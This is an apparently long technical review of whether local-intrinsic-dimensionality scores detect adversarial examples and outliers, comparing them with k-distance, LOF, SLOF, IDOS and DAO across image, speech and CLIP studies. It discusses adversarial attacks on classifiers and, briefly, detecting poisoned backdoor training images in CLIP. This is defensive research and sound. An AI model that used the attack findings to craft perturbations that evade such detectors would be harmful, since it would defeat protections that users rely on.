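Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset for which they could compute the off-manifold distance. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. Because a known program generates every image from these settings, a search over the settings finds the point on the manifold nearest to a given input. For almost every adversarial example, the search led back to the original image. The off-manifold distance was therefore about equal to the size of the attack, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

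They found the same with EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. This second result is less informative than it looks, because almost any change to an image moves it nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. EMNIST images have 784 coordinates, so on average only 50/784 of the squared length of random noise lies inside a given 50-dimensional space. A noisy image is therefore about 97% of the noise's length away from that space.

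This matters for the 2018 detector because the noisy control images must have been about as far off the manifold in pixels as the adversarial ones. Yet their softmax estimates were the same as those of normal images, so distance in pixels cannot explain why the adversarial images' estimates differed. The same point may also explain why Ma and colleagues found FGM harder to detect than Opt on CIFAR-10, although FGM moved images much further. If an image's neighbours lie 5.5 away, moving it 2.74 straight off the manifold, FGM's average displacement, raises the growth rate by a quarter, but noise of the same size raises it about as much.

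The model also affects where its adversarial examples lie. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, brings the adversarial examples made against that network closer to the image manifold. Training on stronger attacks brought them closer still. If the estimate follows distance from the manifold, an attack of a given size should raise it less in an adversarially trained network.

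### Errors on the manifold

Networks also make errors on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used data spread evenly over two concentric spheres, with one class on each. Its attack moves an input in small steps that increase the model's error and returns it to its sphere after each step, so any error it finds is a possible data point whose class has not changed. Because the data are spread evenly, F(r) is the same at every point on the same sphere, whether or not the model classifies that point correctly. LID estimates in the input space can therefore differ between correct and misclassified points on that sphere only by chance.

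Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors by changing the settings used to generate an image, rather than editing its pixels directly. For datasets with no known generating program, they trained a generative model to approximate one. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often and test error fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors.

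It is less clear how easy such errors are to find. Stutz and colleagues found them much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 images with steps restricted to directions either along a flat approximation of the manifold or perpendicular to it. The perpendicular attacks needed much smaller changes than the attacks along the manifold, and only slightly larger ones than unrestricted attacks. These perpendicular changes looked like noise, whereas the attack along the manifold turned a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings.

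On the other hand, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for its approximately on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones. The conflict may come from different approximations of the manifold or different limits on the size of the change to the input. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) treats the question as extremely hard to settle for natural images and instead uses data from a known generating process.

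### What diffusion models can measure

Diffusion models might let us measure how far natural images lie from the data manifold. Such a model learns a score, a vector that points in the direction in which the log-density of noisy data rises fastest. Kamkari and colleagues describe a result that, as the noise becomes small, the score points towards the manifold at right angles to it. If the manifold is flat and evenly filled, adding noise with standard deviation σ to the data makes the density at height δ above the manifold proportional to exp(−δ²/(2σ²)). The score there has length δ/σ², so multiplying its length by σ² gives the distance δ.

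*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that stronger perturbations give larger score norms, and interprets this as greater distance from the high-density region. The calculation above supports this interpretation, but the score norm can also be large for points on the manifold that lie in the tail of the data distribution. Measuring δ would require separating these two effects and using a noise level small enough that the manifold looks flat.

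The distance an attacked image moves when a diffusion model cleans it is a poor estimate of δ. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an attacked image and then removes it to try to remove the attack too. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the cleaned image ended up four or five times as far from the original as the attack limit allowed. Cleaning must therefore have moved the attacked image at least about three times that limit, whereas δ can't exceed the size of the attack if the original image lies on the manifold.

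### Position inside the network

Whether an attack can raise the estimate in a later layer depends on how much the network stretches the attack's displacement relative to the distances between normal images. Suppose that, by some layer, the network has multiplied the displacement by A and those distances by B. The ratio of the displacement to the neighbour distances has then changed by a factor of A/B. An Opt attack on CIFAR-10 starts with a ratio of about 0.37/5.5. By the off-manifold formula, A/B would have to be about 5 to raise the growth rate by 10%, and about 15 to double it. The network usually stretches random noise less than it stretches an attack.

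*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal representations of models that relate images to text, including CLIP, which represents images and captions in a shared space. In CLIP's image representations, attacked images had larger components in the directions in which clean images vary little. They also lay further from the flat space formed by the ten directions in which clean images vary most. But they shifted considerably along the main directions of the clean data too, so the attack did more than move them directly away from that space.

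The paper also gives a theorem to show that attacks push representations off the manifold, but its formula for the best attack doesn't seem to support this. The formula multiplies every component of the representation by a factor below 1, which cannot increase the distance from a flat manifold through the origin, so the paper's measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also attacked two networks, ALBEF and TCL, which compute an image representation and then fuse it with the text. Some attacks targeted the image representation and others targeted the fused one, but all had the same limit on how much they could change each pixel. The table shows how well each attack on the Flickr30k photographs could be detected from an image's mean distance to its ten nearest clean images, measured in the image representation.

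| Network | AUC, attack on the image representation | AUC, attack on the fused representation |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 99.75% | 54.84% |
| TCL | 96.10% | 32.89% |

An AUC of 32.89% means the attacked images were usually closer to clean images than unattacked images were. Attacks with the same pixel limit can therefore leave an image far from the data or unusually near it, depending on which layer the attacker targets.

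Later layers aren't always the most informative. In speech models, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues found the clearest separation between attacks and noise in the early layers. They also compared two attacks of equal energy, one designed to move the final representation as far as possible and the other to disrupt the transcription. At the strongest level, the first raised the average LID estimate in WavLM by 16.03 and the second by 10.51. This is consistent with the estimate following displacement, but the result isn't robust. In wav2vec 2.0 the first attack also raised the estimate more, by 10.11 compared with 6.21, but fixing k at 100 reversed the order, with increases of 9.42 and 10.60. These figures are also changes in the LID estimate, not distances to clean speech.

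Each layer maps the data manifold to a new set of points, so a misclassified input on the manifold is at zero distance from that set in every layer. Its representation may still fall in a sparse gap between classes. An input that is off the manifold in pixel space can also land among the representations of normal images, where it would look ordinary.

### Between the corners of the softmax layer

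At the softmax layer of a ten-class network, images that the network classifies confidently cluster near the ten corners of the output space, where one class has a probability of almost 1. An adversarial example with two probabilities near a half lies between two corners, far from most normal images.

The adversarial example isn't necessarily off the manifold, though. Some ordinary images are ambiguous, and their probabilities may lie along the same stretch between corners. In that case, the adversarial example is in a sparse neighbourhood. One could test this without an attack by checking whether ordinary images whose probabilities are split between classes also get high softmax estimates.

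The softmax layer has at most nine directions, so an estimate well above nine cannot be a count of them. Such estimates arise easily. In the earlier idealised example, an input midway between two corners got an estimate of 1.9 because exactly 20 of the 100 normal images belonged to those two classes. A random minibatch from ten equally common classes contains at least 21 such images a little under half the time, and in that case all 20 neighbours that the code uses are about 0.71 away. If their distances are spread evenly from 0.70 to 0.71, the estimate is about 140.

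Nobody seems to have published the raw estimates for real adversarial examples at this layer. Ma and colleagues rescaled the estimates in their plot to run from 0 to 1, so readers can't tell whether any exceeded nine. Their released code computes the raw estimates, so this would be easy to check.

### Estimates at different levels of confidence

Changing the attack's confidence setting, κ, moves adversarial examples relative to the clusters of normal images, so it can test whether the estimate follows their position. κ is the minimum amount by which the wrong class's score must exceed the next highest score. Softmax turns differences in score into ratios of probability, so at κ = 0 the two leading classes can be tied, while at κ = 10 the wrong class is at least 22,000 times as probable as any other. Raising κ from 0 to 10 can therefore move an example from between two corners of the space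 of softmax probabilities to very near one of them.

Lu and colleagues trained and tested the LID detector at five settings, using the networks that Ma and colleagues released. The table gives the AUC in percent. One version of EAD chooses the candidate image with the smallest combined penalty, and the other chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute changes.

| κ | CIFAR-10, Opt | CIFAR-10, EAD (combined) | CIFAR-10, EAD (sum) | MNIST, Opt | MNIST, EAD (combined) |
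|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05 | 82.22 | 93.85 | 89.19 | 87.85 |
| 10 | 93.87 | 92.31 | 87.15 | 85.99 | 84.48 |
| 20 | 83.24 | 87.11 | 84.58 | 78.61 | 78.98 |
| 30 | 82.87 | 82.90 | 81.42 | 77.75 | 78.23 |
| 40 | 82.87 | 82.86 | 83.00 | 81.94 | 81.97 |

Opt on CIFAR-10 behaves much as the position reading predicts. Examples near the boundary are easy to detect, and confident ones, which may lie inside another class's cluster, are harder. The AUC keeps falling between κ = 10 and κ = 20, although the examples are already at a corner of the softmax layer, so earlier layers must also contribute. For perturbations of a given size, the theoretical bounds in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* are lowest when the input moves towards a normal reference point and highest when it moves away.

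On MNIST the AUC falls until κ = 30 and then rises again. Position could explain this too, because in the layers before softmax, an example classified with very high confidence may have passed through the other class's cluster and come out on the far side. BIM-b gives some support for this. It usually pushes images well past the boundary, yet LID and kernel density (KD) both detect it very well on CIFAR-10. The KD result means that BIM-b images are unusually far from the training images of their predicted class, even though the network classifies them with high confidence.

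But two results in the table don't fit the position reading. The combined version of EAD on CIFAR-10 is hardest to detect at κ = 0, apart from tiny differences, and much easier at κ = 10. The position reading predicts the opposite if the attack's examples stop near the boundary. Also, the AUC levels off near 82% on CIFAR-10 instead of falling to 50%, so the detector must use something that high confidence does not remove. This could be the bias from the genuine neighbour that the code discards, but its combined effect over several layers is unknown.

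Lu and colleagues also trained a detector on all five settings at once. For Opt on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, this lowered the AUC from 99.05% to 84.18% and the share of adversarial examples flagged from 89.17% to 44.58%. The drops may occur because examples near the boundary and examples inside a cluster have different patterns of LID estimates across the layers, and the detector has to use one set of weights for both. If all adversarial regions had a high LID, training on a wider range of examples shouldn't reduce detection this much.

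### Examples made on another network

Lu and colleagues then made adversarial examples on different networks and tested them on the original ones. For Opt on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, the detector flagged only 1.01% of these images. Lu and colleagues take such low rates to mean that LID does not detect the regions that contain transferred examples. But the original network still classified 96.30% of the images correctly, so most of them weren't adversarial for that network.

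The published figures are enough to separate the two groups because they include the share of images that the network classified correctly and the detector did not flag. Subtracting that share from the total share classified correctly gives the share that was flagged but did not fool the network. The other flagged images did fool it. The table shows the results for Opt.

| κ | CIFAR-10: fooled the network | CIFAR-10: flagged, if fooled | CIFAR-10: flagged, if not fooled | MNIST: fooled the network | MNIST: flagged, if fooled | MNIST: flagged, if not fooled |
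|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 0% | 1% | 1.1% | 44% | 26% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 44% | 8% | 9.6% | 41% | 39% |
| 20 | 9.1% | 51% | 13% | 42.0% | 32% | 37% |
| 30 | 11.9% | 44% | 14% | 76.6% | 34% | 53% |
| 40 | 15.6% | 38% | 14% | 94.8% | 35% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10 at κ = 20 and above, the detector flagged transferred images that fooled the network about as often as examples made directly on it, which it flagged 40% to 43% of the time. The low overall rates are therefore mostly due to transferred images that failed to fool the network. At κ = 0, however, the detector flagged 89% of the direct examples but apparently none of the successful transferred ones. Position may explain this difference, because an attack made directly on a network stops at that network's boundary, while a transferred example can land well inside another class. The comparison involves fewer than 40 transferred images,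 though.

On MNIST at the highest settings, the detector flagged the harmless images *more* often than the successful ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it detects adversarial regions, because the harmless images aren't in one. They may have moved close to the boundary without crossing it, which would put them between clusters. Opt also moved MNIST images a long way in pixel space, by 4.21 on average in Ma and colleagues' tests, more than eleven times as far as CIFAR-10 images. Position may therefore affect the MNIST estimates even at the input layer.

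### The comparison that would decide

These results suggest that the estimate depends on where an input lies relative to normal data, but none of them measures that position directly. A decisive experiment would compare misclassified inputs that had been moved the same distance on and off the manifold. The distances would have to match in the layer where one computes the estimate, because equal changes in pixels can become very unequal in later layers. The network's confidence should match too, so that neither group is closer to a decision boundary. The experiment would also need correctly classified images that had been moved equally far on and off the manifold.

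If distance from the manifold raises the estimate, the off-manifold images should have higher estimates whether or not they fool the network. If the adversarial region raises it, both kinds of error should have higher estimates than the correctly classified images. If only inputs between clusters have high estimates, whether on or off the manifold, that would support the sparse-neighbourhood explanation.

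No published study appears to have done this. Stutz and colleagues had both kinds of error and exact off-manifold distances, but did not compute LID. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* produced both kinds from the same images, but the on-manifold changes were much larger than the off-manifold ones. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues computed LID for attacks and noise of matched energy, but restricted neither to the manifold. The artificial letters would suit a first test, because the program that generates them gives the exact manifold and can produce as many normal images as the LID estimates need.

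## Is a dimension detector a density or distance test in another form?

An LID estimate uses only the distances from an input to its k nearest neighbours. Older outlier detectors use the same distances, either directly or to estimate density. *SupLID* (2025), a paper on finding unfamiliar content in images that a network labels pixel by pixel, notes this overlap but adds that LID adapts to changes in dimension from place to place. A high LID estimate might therefore measure the same thing as a long distance or a low density. Whether it does depends on what information each score keeps from the distances.

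### Shape and size

Inverting the LID formula gives

1 / (LID estimate) = ln r_k − (mean of ln r_i).

The mean of the logarithms of the distances is the logarithm of their geometric mean, g, so the estimate equals 1 / ln(r_k / g) and depends only on the ratio r_k / g. For distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, g is 2.21, the ratio is 1.81 and the estimate is 1.69, as before.

The estimate therefore depends only on the ratios between the distances, while the k-distance is the largest of them, so neither number determines the other. As shown earlier, multiplying every distance by ten changes the k-distance but not the estimate. Distances of 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 have the same k-distance as 1, 2, 3 and 4, but they give a different estimate, 26.

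At a fixed k-distance r_k, the LID estimate determines the geometric mean g of the neighbour distances, because g = r_k · exp(−1 / estimate). An estimate of 2 puts the geometric mean at 61% of the k-distance, and an estimate of 20 puts it at 95%. If the distances follow a power law with exponent m, their ordinary mean is m/(m + 1) of the k-distance, or 67% for m = 2 and 95% for m = 20. So a detector that uses the mean distance to the k neighbours responds slightly to LID. At a fixed k-distance, raising m from 2 to 20 increases its score by 43%.

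The estimate also discards some information about the relative distances. Distances of 0.5, 3, 4 and 4 have the same largest value and the same product as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so they also give an estimate of 1.69, although the nearest neighbour is half as far away. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) describes multiLID, which avoids this loss by giving a classifier each term −ln(r_i / r_k) separately. With k = 10, every image therefore gets 80 numbers instead of eight. These terms still depend only on ratios, so multiLID keeps all the relative distances but discards their absolute scale.

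Houle proved the theoretical counterpart of this split. For any two distances r and w at which F is positive, the theorem can be written as

F(r) = F(w) · exp(−∫ ID(t)/t dt), with the integral running from r to w.

The growth rates at all radii therefore determine F except for the constant F(w). This constant is the share of the data within distance w, and it sets the level of the density.

The noise-based estimator in *LIDL* relies on the same separation. For a point on an m-dimensional manifold in D dimensions, the log-density of the noisy data changes by about (m − D) for each unit increase in the log of the noise scale. The estimator calculates m from this slope, and the density within the manifold affects only the intercept.

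The growth rate can still be seen as a density comparison. Houle describes it as F′(r), the probability per unit of distance at r, divided by F(r)/r, the average probability per unit of distance out to r. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* repeats this description for attacked inputs. The ratio compares different distances from the same input, not the input with other points.

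### Two points with the same density measures

Ma and colleagues used a drawing of an "adversarial" point and a "normal" point to argue that LID measures more than density. The two points have the same number of neighbours, the same mean distance to them, and the same kernel density (0.92), but the LID estimate is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one.

This proves that no formula can compute the LID estimate from those three measures. The density around the two points may still differ, because each measure summarises the neighbourhood at roughly one scale. If both sets of 50 distances follow the power laws that their estimates imply, the expected numbers of neighbours are as follows.

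| Radius | Around the "adversarial" point | Around the "normal" point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.23 | 47 | 31 |

The counts agree at a distance of 0.2, which is also the kernel's bandwidth, the distance over which it averages. A narrower kernel would estimate a lower density at the adversarial point than at the normal one, as a density detector should. Under the same assumption, the k-distance at k = 50 is 0.23 for the adversarial point and 0.31 for the normal one, so a detector based on it would wrongly flag the normal point.

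The drawing also doesn't show why the estimate is high. An input at the centre of an empty circular hole, in data that evenly fill the surrounding plane, gets an estimate of 4.36 when the hole's radius is 57% of the k-distance. The gap alone is enough to produce this estimate, even though the data are two-dimensional. The example shows that LID can add information to a given density measure, but that information may be about where the input lies relative to the data.

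### Density when the dimension varies

Density and dimension can also give different results for data that a model has learned. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, examine generative models that assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. For example, a model trained on pictures of clothing assigns a higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing, although it never generates a digit.

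They explain the puzzle with an artificial example in three dimensions. Suppose that 99% of the data form a thin sheet and 1% form a thin line some way off, each with a spread of 1 along its wide directions and 0.001 along its narrow ones. The density per unit of three-dimensional volume is then about ten times higher at the centre of the line than at the centre of the sheet, because the line's data occupy far less volume. The line therefore has the higher density and the lower dimension, even though a sample has only a 1% chance of coming from it.

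Their detector accepts an input as familiar only if both its density and its LID estimate are high, so it treats a *low* LID as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Ma and colleagues instead expected adversarial examples to have a high LID. An unusual input therefore need not have a high dimension, although this detector estimates LID from the generative model and not from neighbour distances.

The sheet and line also show why a k-distance is not a pure measure of density. As before, the k-distance r_k is roughly (k / (n p V))^(1/m), where p is the density and V is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius 1. If m is the same everywhere, the k-distance ranks inputs by density. If m varies, the densities have different units. On the sheet p is a probability per unit of area, and on the line it is a probability per unit of length, so the two can't be compared on a common scale.

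With a million data points and k = 50, the k-distance is 0.006 at the centre of the line and 0.010 at the centre of the sheet. With k = 1,000, it is 0.125 on the line and 0.045 on the sheet, so which of the two places looks sparser depends on k. In practice, as Anderberg and colleagues note, a single threshold on the k-distance tends to pick out points from the higher-dimensional parts of a dataset, so to that extent a distance detector also detects dimension.

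### The local outlier factor

A single threshold also fails when density varies. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) describes a dataset with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one and two outliers. One outlier lies just outside the tight cluster, closer to it than the points of the loose cluster are to each other. Any distance threshold that flags this outlier also flags many points in the loose cluster. The paper's local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

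LOF takes three steps.

1. The reachability distance from a point p to a neighbour o is the distance between them or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger. This evens out chance differences among points that are very close to o.
2. The local reachability density of p is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its k neighbours.
3. LOF is the average local reachability density of the neighbours, divided by that of p.

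A score near 1 means that p is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a score well above 1 marks it as an outlier. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside a cluster score close to 1. For example, if the largest reachability distance in the cluster is 10% greater than the smallest, these points score between 0.91 and 1.1.

A simplified version, SLOF, replaces the local reachability density with the inverse of the k-distance. For an input x with k-distance r_x, whose neighbours o have k-distances r_o,

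SLOF(x) = mean over the neighbours of (r_x / r_o).

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) present SLOF alongside LID in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, and use such scores to find poisoned training images, which lie in unusually sparse neighbourhoods. SLOF needs distances measured from the neighbours as well as from the input, whereas an LID estimate needs only distances from the input. SLOF also ignores how the neighbours are spread inside r_x. But von Brünken and colleagues point out that, for an outlier near a cluster, full LOF uses the average distance to the neighbours, so it also responds weakly to how those distances are distributed.

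### Replacing density with dimension

Von Brünken and colleagues rewrote LOF so that LID appears in it. At the k-distance, F equals about k/n for every point, so the inverse of the k-distance is proportional to F(r)/r. By the definition of the growth rate, F(r)/r = F′(r)/ID(r). Writing f for the value of F′ at a point's k-distance and ID for the growth rate there, LOF becomes approximately

mean over the neighbours of (f_o / ID_o) / (f_x / ID_x).

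They then drop the f terms, which vary with distance, and keep the rest. The result is the intrinsic dimensionality outlier score:

IDOS(x) = LID(x) × mean over the neighbours of 1/LID(o).

Like LOF, IDOS is near 1 for ordinary points and higher for outliers. The argument for dropping f is that it varies a lot even among ordinary points, which makes outliers harder to distinguish from them.

The simplified version of LOF does not measure dimension, even though growth rates appear in its rewritten form. There, f is the growth rate multiplied by k/(n r_k), so the growth rates cancel and only the k-distances remain. Removing f to get IDOS removes the k-distances and leaves the growth rates, which had no effect on the simplified LOF score. IDOS still compares a point with its neighbours, as LOF does, but it compares their growth rates.

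SLOF and IDOS can each flag an input that is ordinary by the other score. If an input has the same k-distance as its neighbours but an LID estimate of 20 where theirs is 2, its SLOF is 1 and its IDOS is 10. If its LID estimate is 2, like theirs, but its k-distance is 1.2 times as long, its SLOF is 1.2 and its IDOS is 1.

IDOS also differs from the 2018 adversarial detector, which doesn't divide an input's LID estimate by those of its neighbours. An ordinary point in a 20-dimensional part of the data should have a high LID estimate, but its IDOS is near 1 because its neighbours have high estimates too. IDOS therefore doesn't measure extra directions that an input shares with its neighbours.

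Von Brünken and colleagues also recommend estimating LID from fewer than 5% of the data points and from fewer points than a typical cluster contains. The 2018 detector used 20 neighbours out of 100 images, which exceeded both limits on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Houle co-wrote both papers.

### Using dimension as an exponent

Anderberg and colleagues combine the two kinds of information in their dimensionality-aware outlier score, DAO. They start with the ratio of the density around a neighbour o to the density around the input x. Balls of the same radius have the same volume, so for a small radius r this ratio is F_o(r)/F_x(r).

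Take r to be the input's k-distance, r_x. Then F_x(r_x) is about k/n. The neighbour's own k-distance, r_o, is the radius at which *its* ball holds k points, so F_o(r_o) is also about k/n, and one can replace the other:

F_o(r_x) / F_x(r_x) = F_o(r_x) / F_o(r_o).

Everything on the right now concerns balls around the neighbour. At small radii, probability around the neighbour grows as a power of the radius, and the exponent is the neighbour's LID. The density ratio is therefore about (r_x / r_o)^LID(o). Averaging over the k neighbours gives

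DAO(x) = mean over the neighbours of (r_x / r_o)^LID(o).

Suppose the input's k-distance is 1.2 times that of each neighbour. SLOF is then 1.2 regardless of dimension. If the neighbours lie on a two-dimensional sheet, DAO is 1.2² = 1.44, so the density around the input is about 69% of the density around its neighbours. If they lie on a 20-dimensional manifold, DAO is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, so the density around the input is less than 3% of that around its neighbours.

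The exponent also matters for judging whether a ratio could be due to chance. If the data are evenly spread and k = 20, a k-distance varies randomly by about 11% in two dimensions but only about 1% in 20. A ratio of 1.2 could easily arise by chance on the two-dimensional sheet, but not on the 20-dimensional manifold.

Anderberg et al. and Huang et al. both observe that SLOF is DAO with every exponent set to 1. SLOF is therefore a true density ratio only for data on curves, where the dimension is 1. But if all the data have the same dimension, raising every ratio to the same power changes the ranking very little, so the exponent matters mainly when dimension varies across the dataset.

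The exponent also has to be accurate. Amsaleg and colleagues got an average estimate of 12.4 for 20-dimensional data, and using 12.4 instead of 20 as the exponent lowers the score from 38 to 9.6.

### Why the exponent belongs to the neighbour

DAO does not use the LID estimate at the input. Anderberg and colleagues get this right in the derivation and formula, but in discussing their results they once say that SLOF assumes an LID of 1 at the test point. SLOF actually makes that assumption about the test point's neighbours.

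This is because they assume the distribution is continuous everywhere except perhaps at the suspect input, so an ordinary neighbour should have an LID but the input may not.

The reason is sound, and the algebra alone would not have ruled out using the input's LID. If we compare densities at the neighbour's k-distance instead of the input's, the same substitution gives F_x(r_x)/F_x(r_o), which is about (r_x / r_o)^LID(x). This version is equally valid when the input has an LID and both radii are small. It fails for an input off the manifold, which has no LID to use as the exponent.

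Suppose the input lies above an evenly filled plane, at a height of 0.9 times its k-distance. Its k-distance is then 2.29 times that of its neighbours, and DAO is 2.29² = 5.3. The LID estimate at the input is 19.7. Using that as the exponent would give a score of about 13 million, because the input's height would increase both the ratio of the k-distances and the exponent.

DAO treats LID as a property of the ordinary data nearby and uses it to convert distances into densities. Unlike in the adversarial detector, a high LID in DAO is not evidence of anything unusual.

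The quantity DAO estimates equals 1 wherever the density is smooth and positive, because the input and its closest neighbours then have almost the same density. With unlimited data, even a point far out in the tail of a Gaussian would score 1. Only a break in the density at the input itself would raise that score, so a high score in a smooth but sparse region comes from the finite sample, as does a high LID estimate there. In the theorem behind DAO, the balls used to measure density shrink before the ball containing the neighbours does, and Anderberg and colleagues note that reversing the order might not give the same answer.

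### When the scores agree

For inputs above an evenly filled plane, LID, SLOF, IDOS and DAO all carry the same information. A ball around the input that holds k points cuts the plane in a disc, and the ball around a neighbour in the plane cuts it in a disc of the same size. If the two balls have radii r_x and r_o, and the input is at height δ above the plane, Pythagoras's theorem gives r_x² = r_o² + δ², apart from random variation in the sample. The equivalence of the four scores then follows from the earlier formula for the LID estimate.

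| δ as a fraction of the input's k-distance | SLOF | IDOS | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 100 | 50 |

All three scores rise with δ, as does the LID estimate, which is twice the IDOS here, so they all rank these inputs in the same order. For this kind of anomaly, an LID detector reduces to a test of how far the input lies from the data, relative to the data's spacing. The same holds for a flat manifold of any other dimension, although the sizes of the scores differ. For an input above a 20-dimensional manifold, with δ at half the k-distance, SLOF is still 1.15, IDOS is 1.4 and DAO is 18.

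One part of the link holds for any dataset. Let o be the input's nearest neighbour, at distance d, and let S be the input's k-distance divided by that of o. At least k data points lie within d + r_o of the input, by the triangle inequality, so r_x cannot exceed d + r_o. The nearest neighbour is therefore at least r_x(1 − 1/S) away. When S is large, all k distances fall in a narrow band just below r_x, and the LID estimate must be at least

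1 / ln(S / (S − 1)).

If an input's k-distance is S times that of its nearest neighbour, its LID estimate is at least 1/ln(S/(S − 1)), which is 1.4 for S = 2 and 9.5 for S = 10. An input with S = 10 therefore cannot have a low estimate, whatever the shape of the data. So a detector that flags high estimates will tend to catch the strongest local outliers, even though it doesn't measure density or compare the input's k-distance with those of its neighbours.

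However, a high LID estimate does not always mean that a point has a low density relative to its neighbours. An ordinary point in an evenly filled 20-dimensional region has an LID of 20 but a SLOF of about 1. The k-distance alone gives no similar bound, because thinning the data evenly increases this distance without changing the LID estimate.

An LID detector is therefore a test on nearest-neighbour distances, and the growth rate compares densities at different distances from one input. But the estimate is not a rescaled k-distance, and one cannot recover it from the density at the input. The claim that LID detectors are local density-ratio tests is nearly right for inputs off a manifold of constant dimension, but wrong where the dimension of the data changes.

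## Which score detects unusual inputs better when all are run on the same data?

The k-distance, LID, SLOF and DAO all rank inputs above an evenly filled flat manifold by their height, so a detector can use any of them equally well. The rankings can differ when the dimension of the data varies or when the unusual inputs resemble one another. In the most direct recent test, on poisoned training images, the k-distance beat LID in almost every case. Studies of outlier detection do find LID useful, but the largest uses it to correct distances rather than as a score on its own. The main results on adversarial images and prompts don't include a k-distance baseline, which makes it harder to compare the scores there.

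### Outliers made by mixing sources

IDOS compares an input's LID estimate with those of its neighbours. In 2015, von Brünken and colleagues tested it on four large datasets against LOF and two detectors designed for data with many coordinates, FastABOD and SOD. FastABOD measures how much the angles between pairs of other points vary as seen from the input, and SOD looks for outliers in subsets of the coordinates.

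One dataset was the collection of photographs described earlier, with changes of lighting as outliers. In the other three, they made the outliers by mixing sources:

- For music, an ordinary item joins segments of recordings from the same group, and an outlier joins segments from different groups.
- For product reviews, an ordinary item is a weighted average of two reviews by one person, and an outlier is an average of reviews by two people.
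- For news, an ordinary item combines the versions of one article in five languages, and an outlier combines five unrelated articles, each in a different language.

| Dataset | Coordinates | Outliers | How IDOS compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 612 | 1,000 of 73,000 | About level with LOF, behind FastABOD |
| Music | 1,380 | 1,000 of 77,000 | Ahead of all the others when the LID estimates used 300 neighbours |
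| Reviews | 10,000 | 1,225 of 22,975 | Ahead of LOF and FastABOD; only SOD came close on AUC |
| News | 107,756 | 720 of 106,701 | Ahead of LOF; the others needed too much computation |

On the news data, IDOS had an AUC of 99.67%. This means that, on average, only 0.33% of the ordinary articles scored higher than an outlier, though that is still about 350 articles. Of the 720 items with the highest IDOS scores, 581 were outliers. LOF also had a fairly high AUC, but far fewer of its 720 highest-scoring items were outliers.

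IDOS beat LOF on music and reviews, where the LID estimates of outliers and ordinary items overlapped considerably, but not on the photographs, where the estimates were well separated. High LID alone therefore doesn't explain IDOS's advantage, and comparing each input with its neighbours probably matters too. The way the outliers were made also suggests that their position matters, because an average of two people's reviews lies on the straight line between them and can easily fall in a gap between clusters.

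However, von Brünken and colleagues tested neither plain LID nor the k-distance. On the news data, IDOS used up to 5,000 neighbours to estimate LID, while LOF used at most 300, so some of IDOS's advantage may come from its larger neighbourhood.

### Outliers in the tail of a cluster

In the largest comparison, Anderberg and colleagues tested DAO against the k-distance, SLOF and LOF on more than 800 datasets. DAO uses the neighbours' LID estimates to turn distances into density ratios.

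The datasets include 480 synthetic ones, each containing two Gaussian clusters of 800 points. One cluster has eight dimensions and the other has between 2 and 32. A point counts as an outlier if it is further from the centre of its cluster than 95% of points drawn from that Gaussian are expected to be. These outliers lie in the same flat space as the rest of their cluster, so their off-manifold distance is zero and a score can detect them only by the sparsity around them.

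All four scores did equally well when both clusters had eight dimensions. As the difference in dimension grew, DAO with the standard LID estimator continued to do as well, while the others got worse. For each dimension of difference, DAO's lead in AUC grew by about 1 percentage point over the k-distance, 0.18 over SLOF and 0.13 over LOF. At the largest difference, 24 dimensions, this adds up to about 24 points over the k-distance and 3 or 4 over the other two. The k-distance gets worse fastest because it applies a single distance threshold to both clusters, and ordinary points in the higher-dimensional cluster are further apart.

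Anderberg and colleagues did not test plain LID as a score, but it would probably do badly on these data. With k = 20, the growth rate at the k-distance is about 6.3 at the centre of the eight-dimensional cluster and 8.2 at a point just far enough out to count as an outlier. At the centre of a 32-dimensional cluster, it is 15.6. An LID detector would therefore flag central points in the 32-dimensional cluster before outliers in the eight-dimensional one.

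The quality of the LID estimates also matters. When Anderberg and colleagues replaced the standard estimator with the noise-based LIDL, DAO, which corrects for local dimension, did worse on some datasets than SLOF and LOF, which don't. They suspect that LIDL's neural network learns mainly from ordinary points and so estimates LID poorly near outliers.

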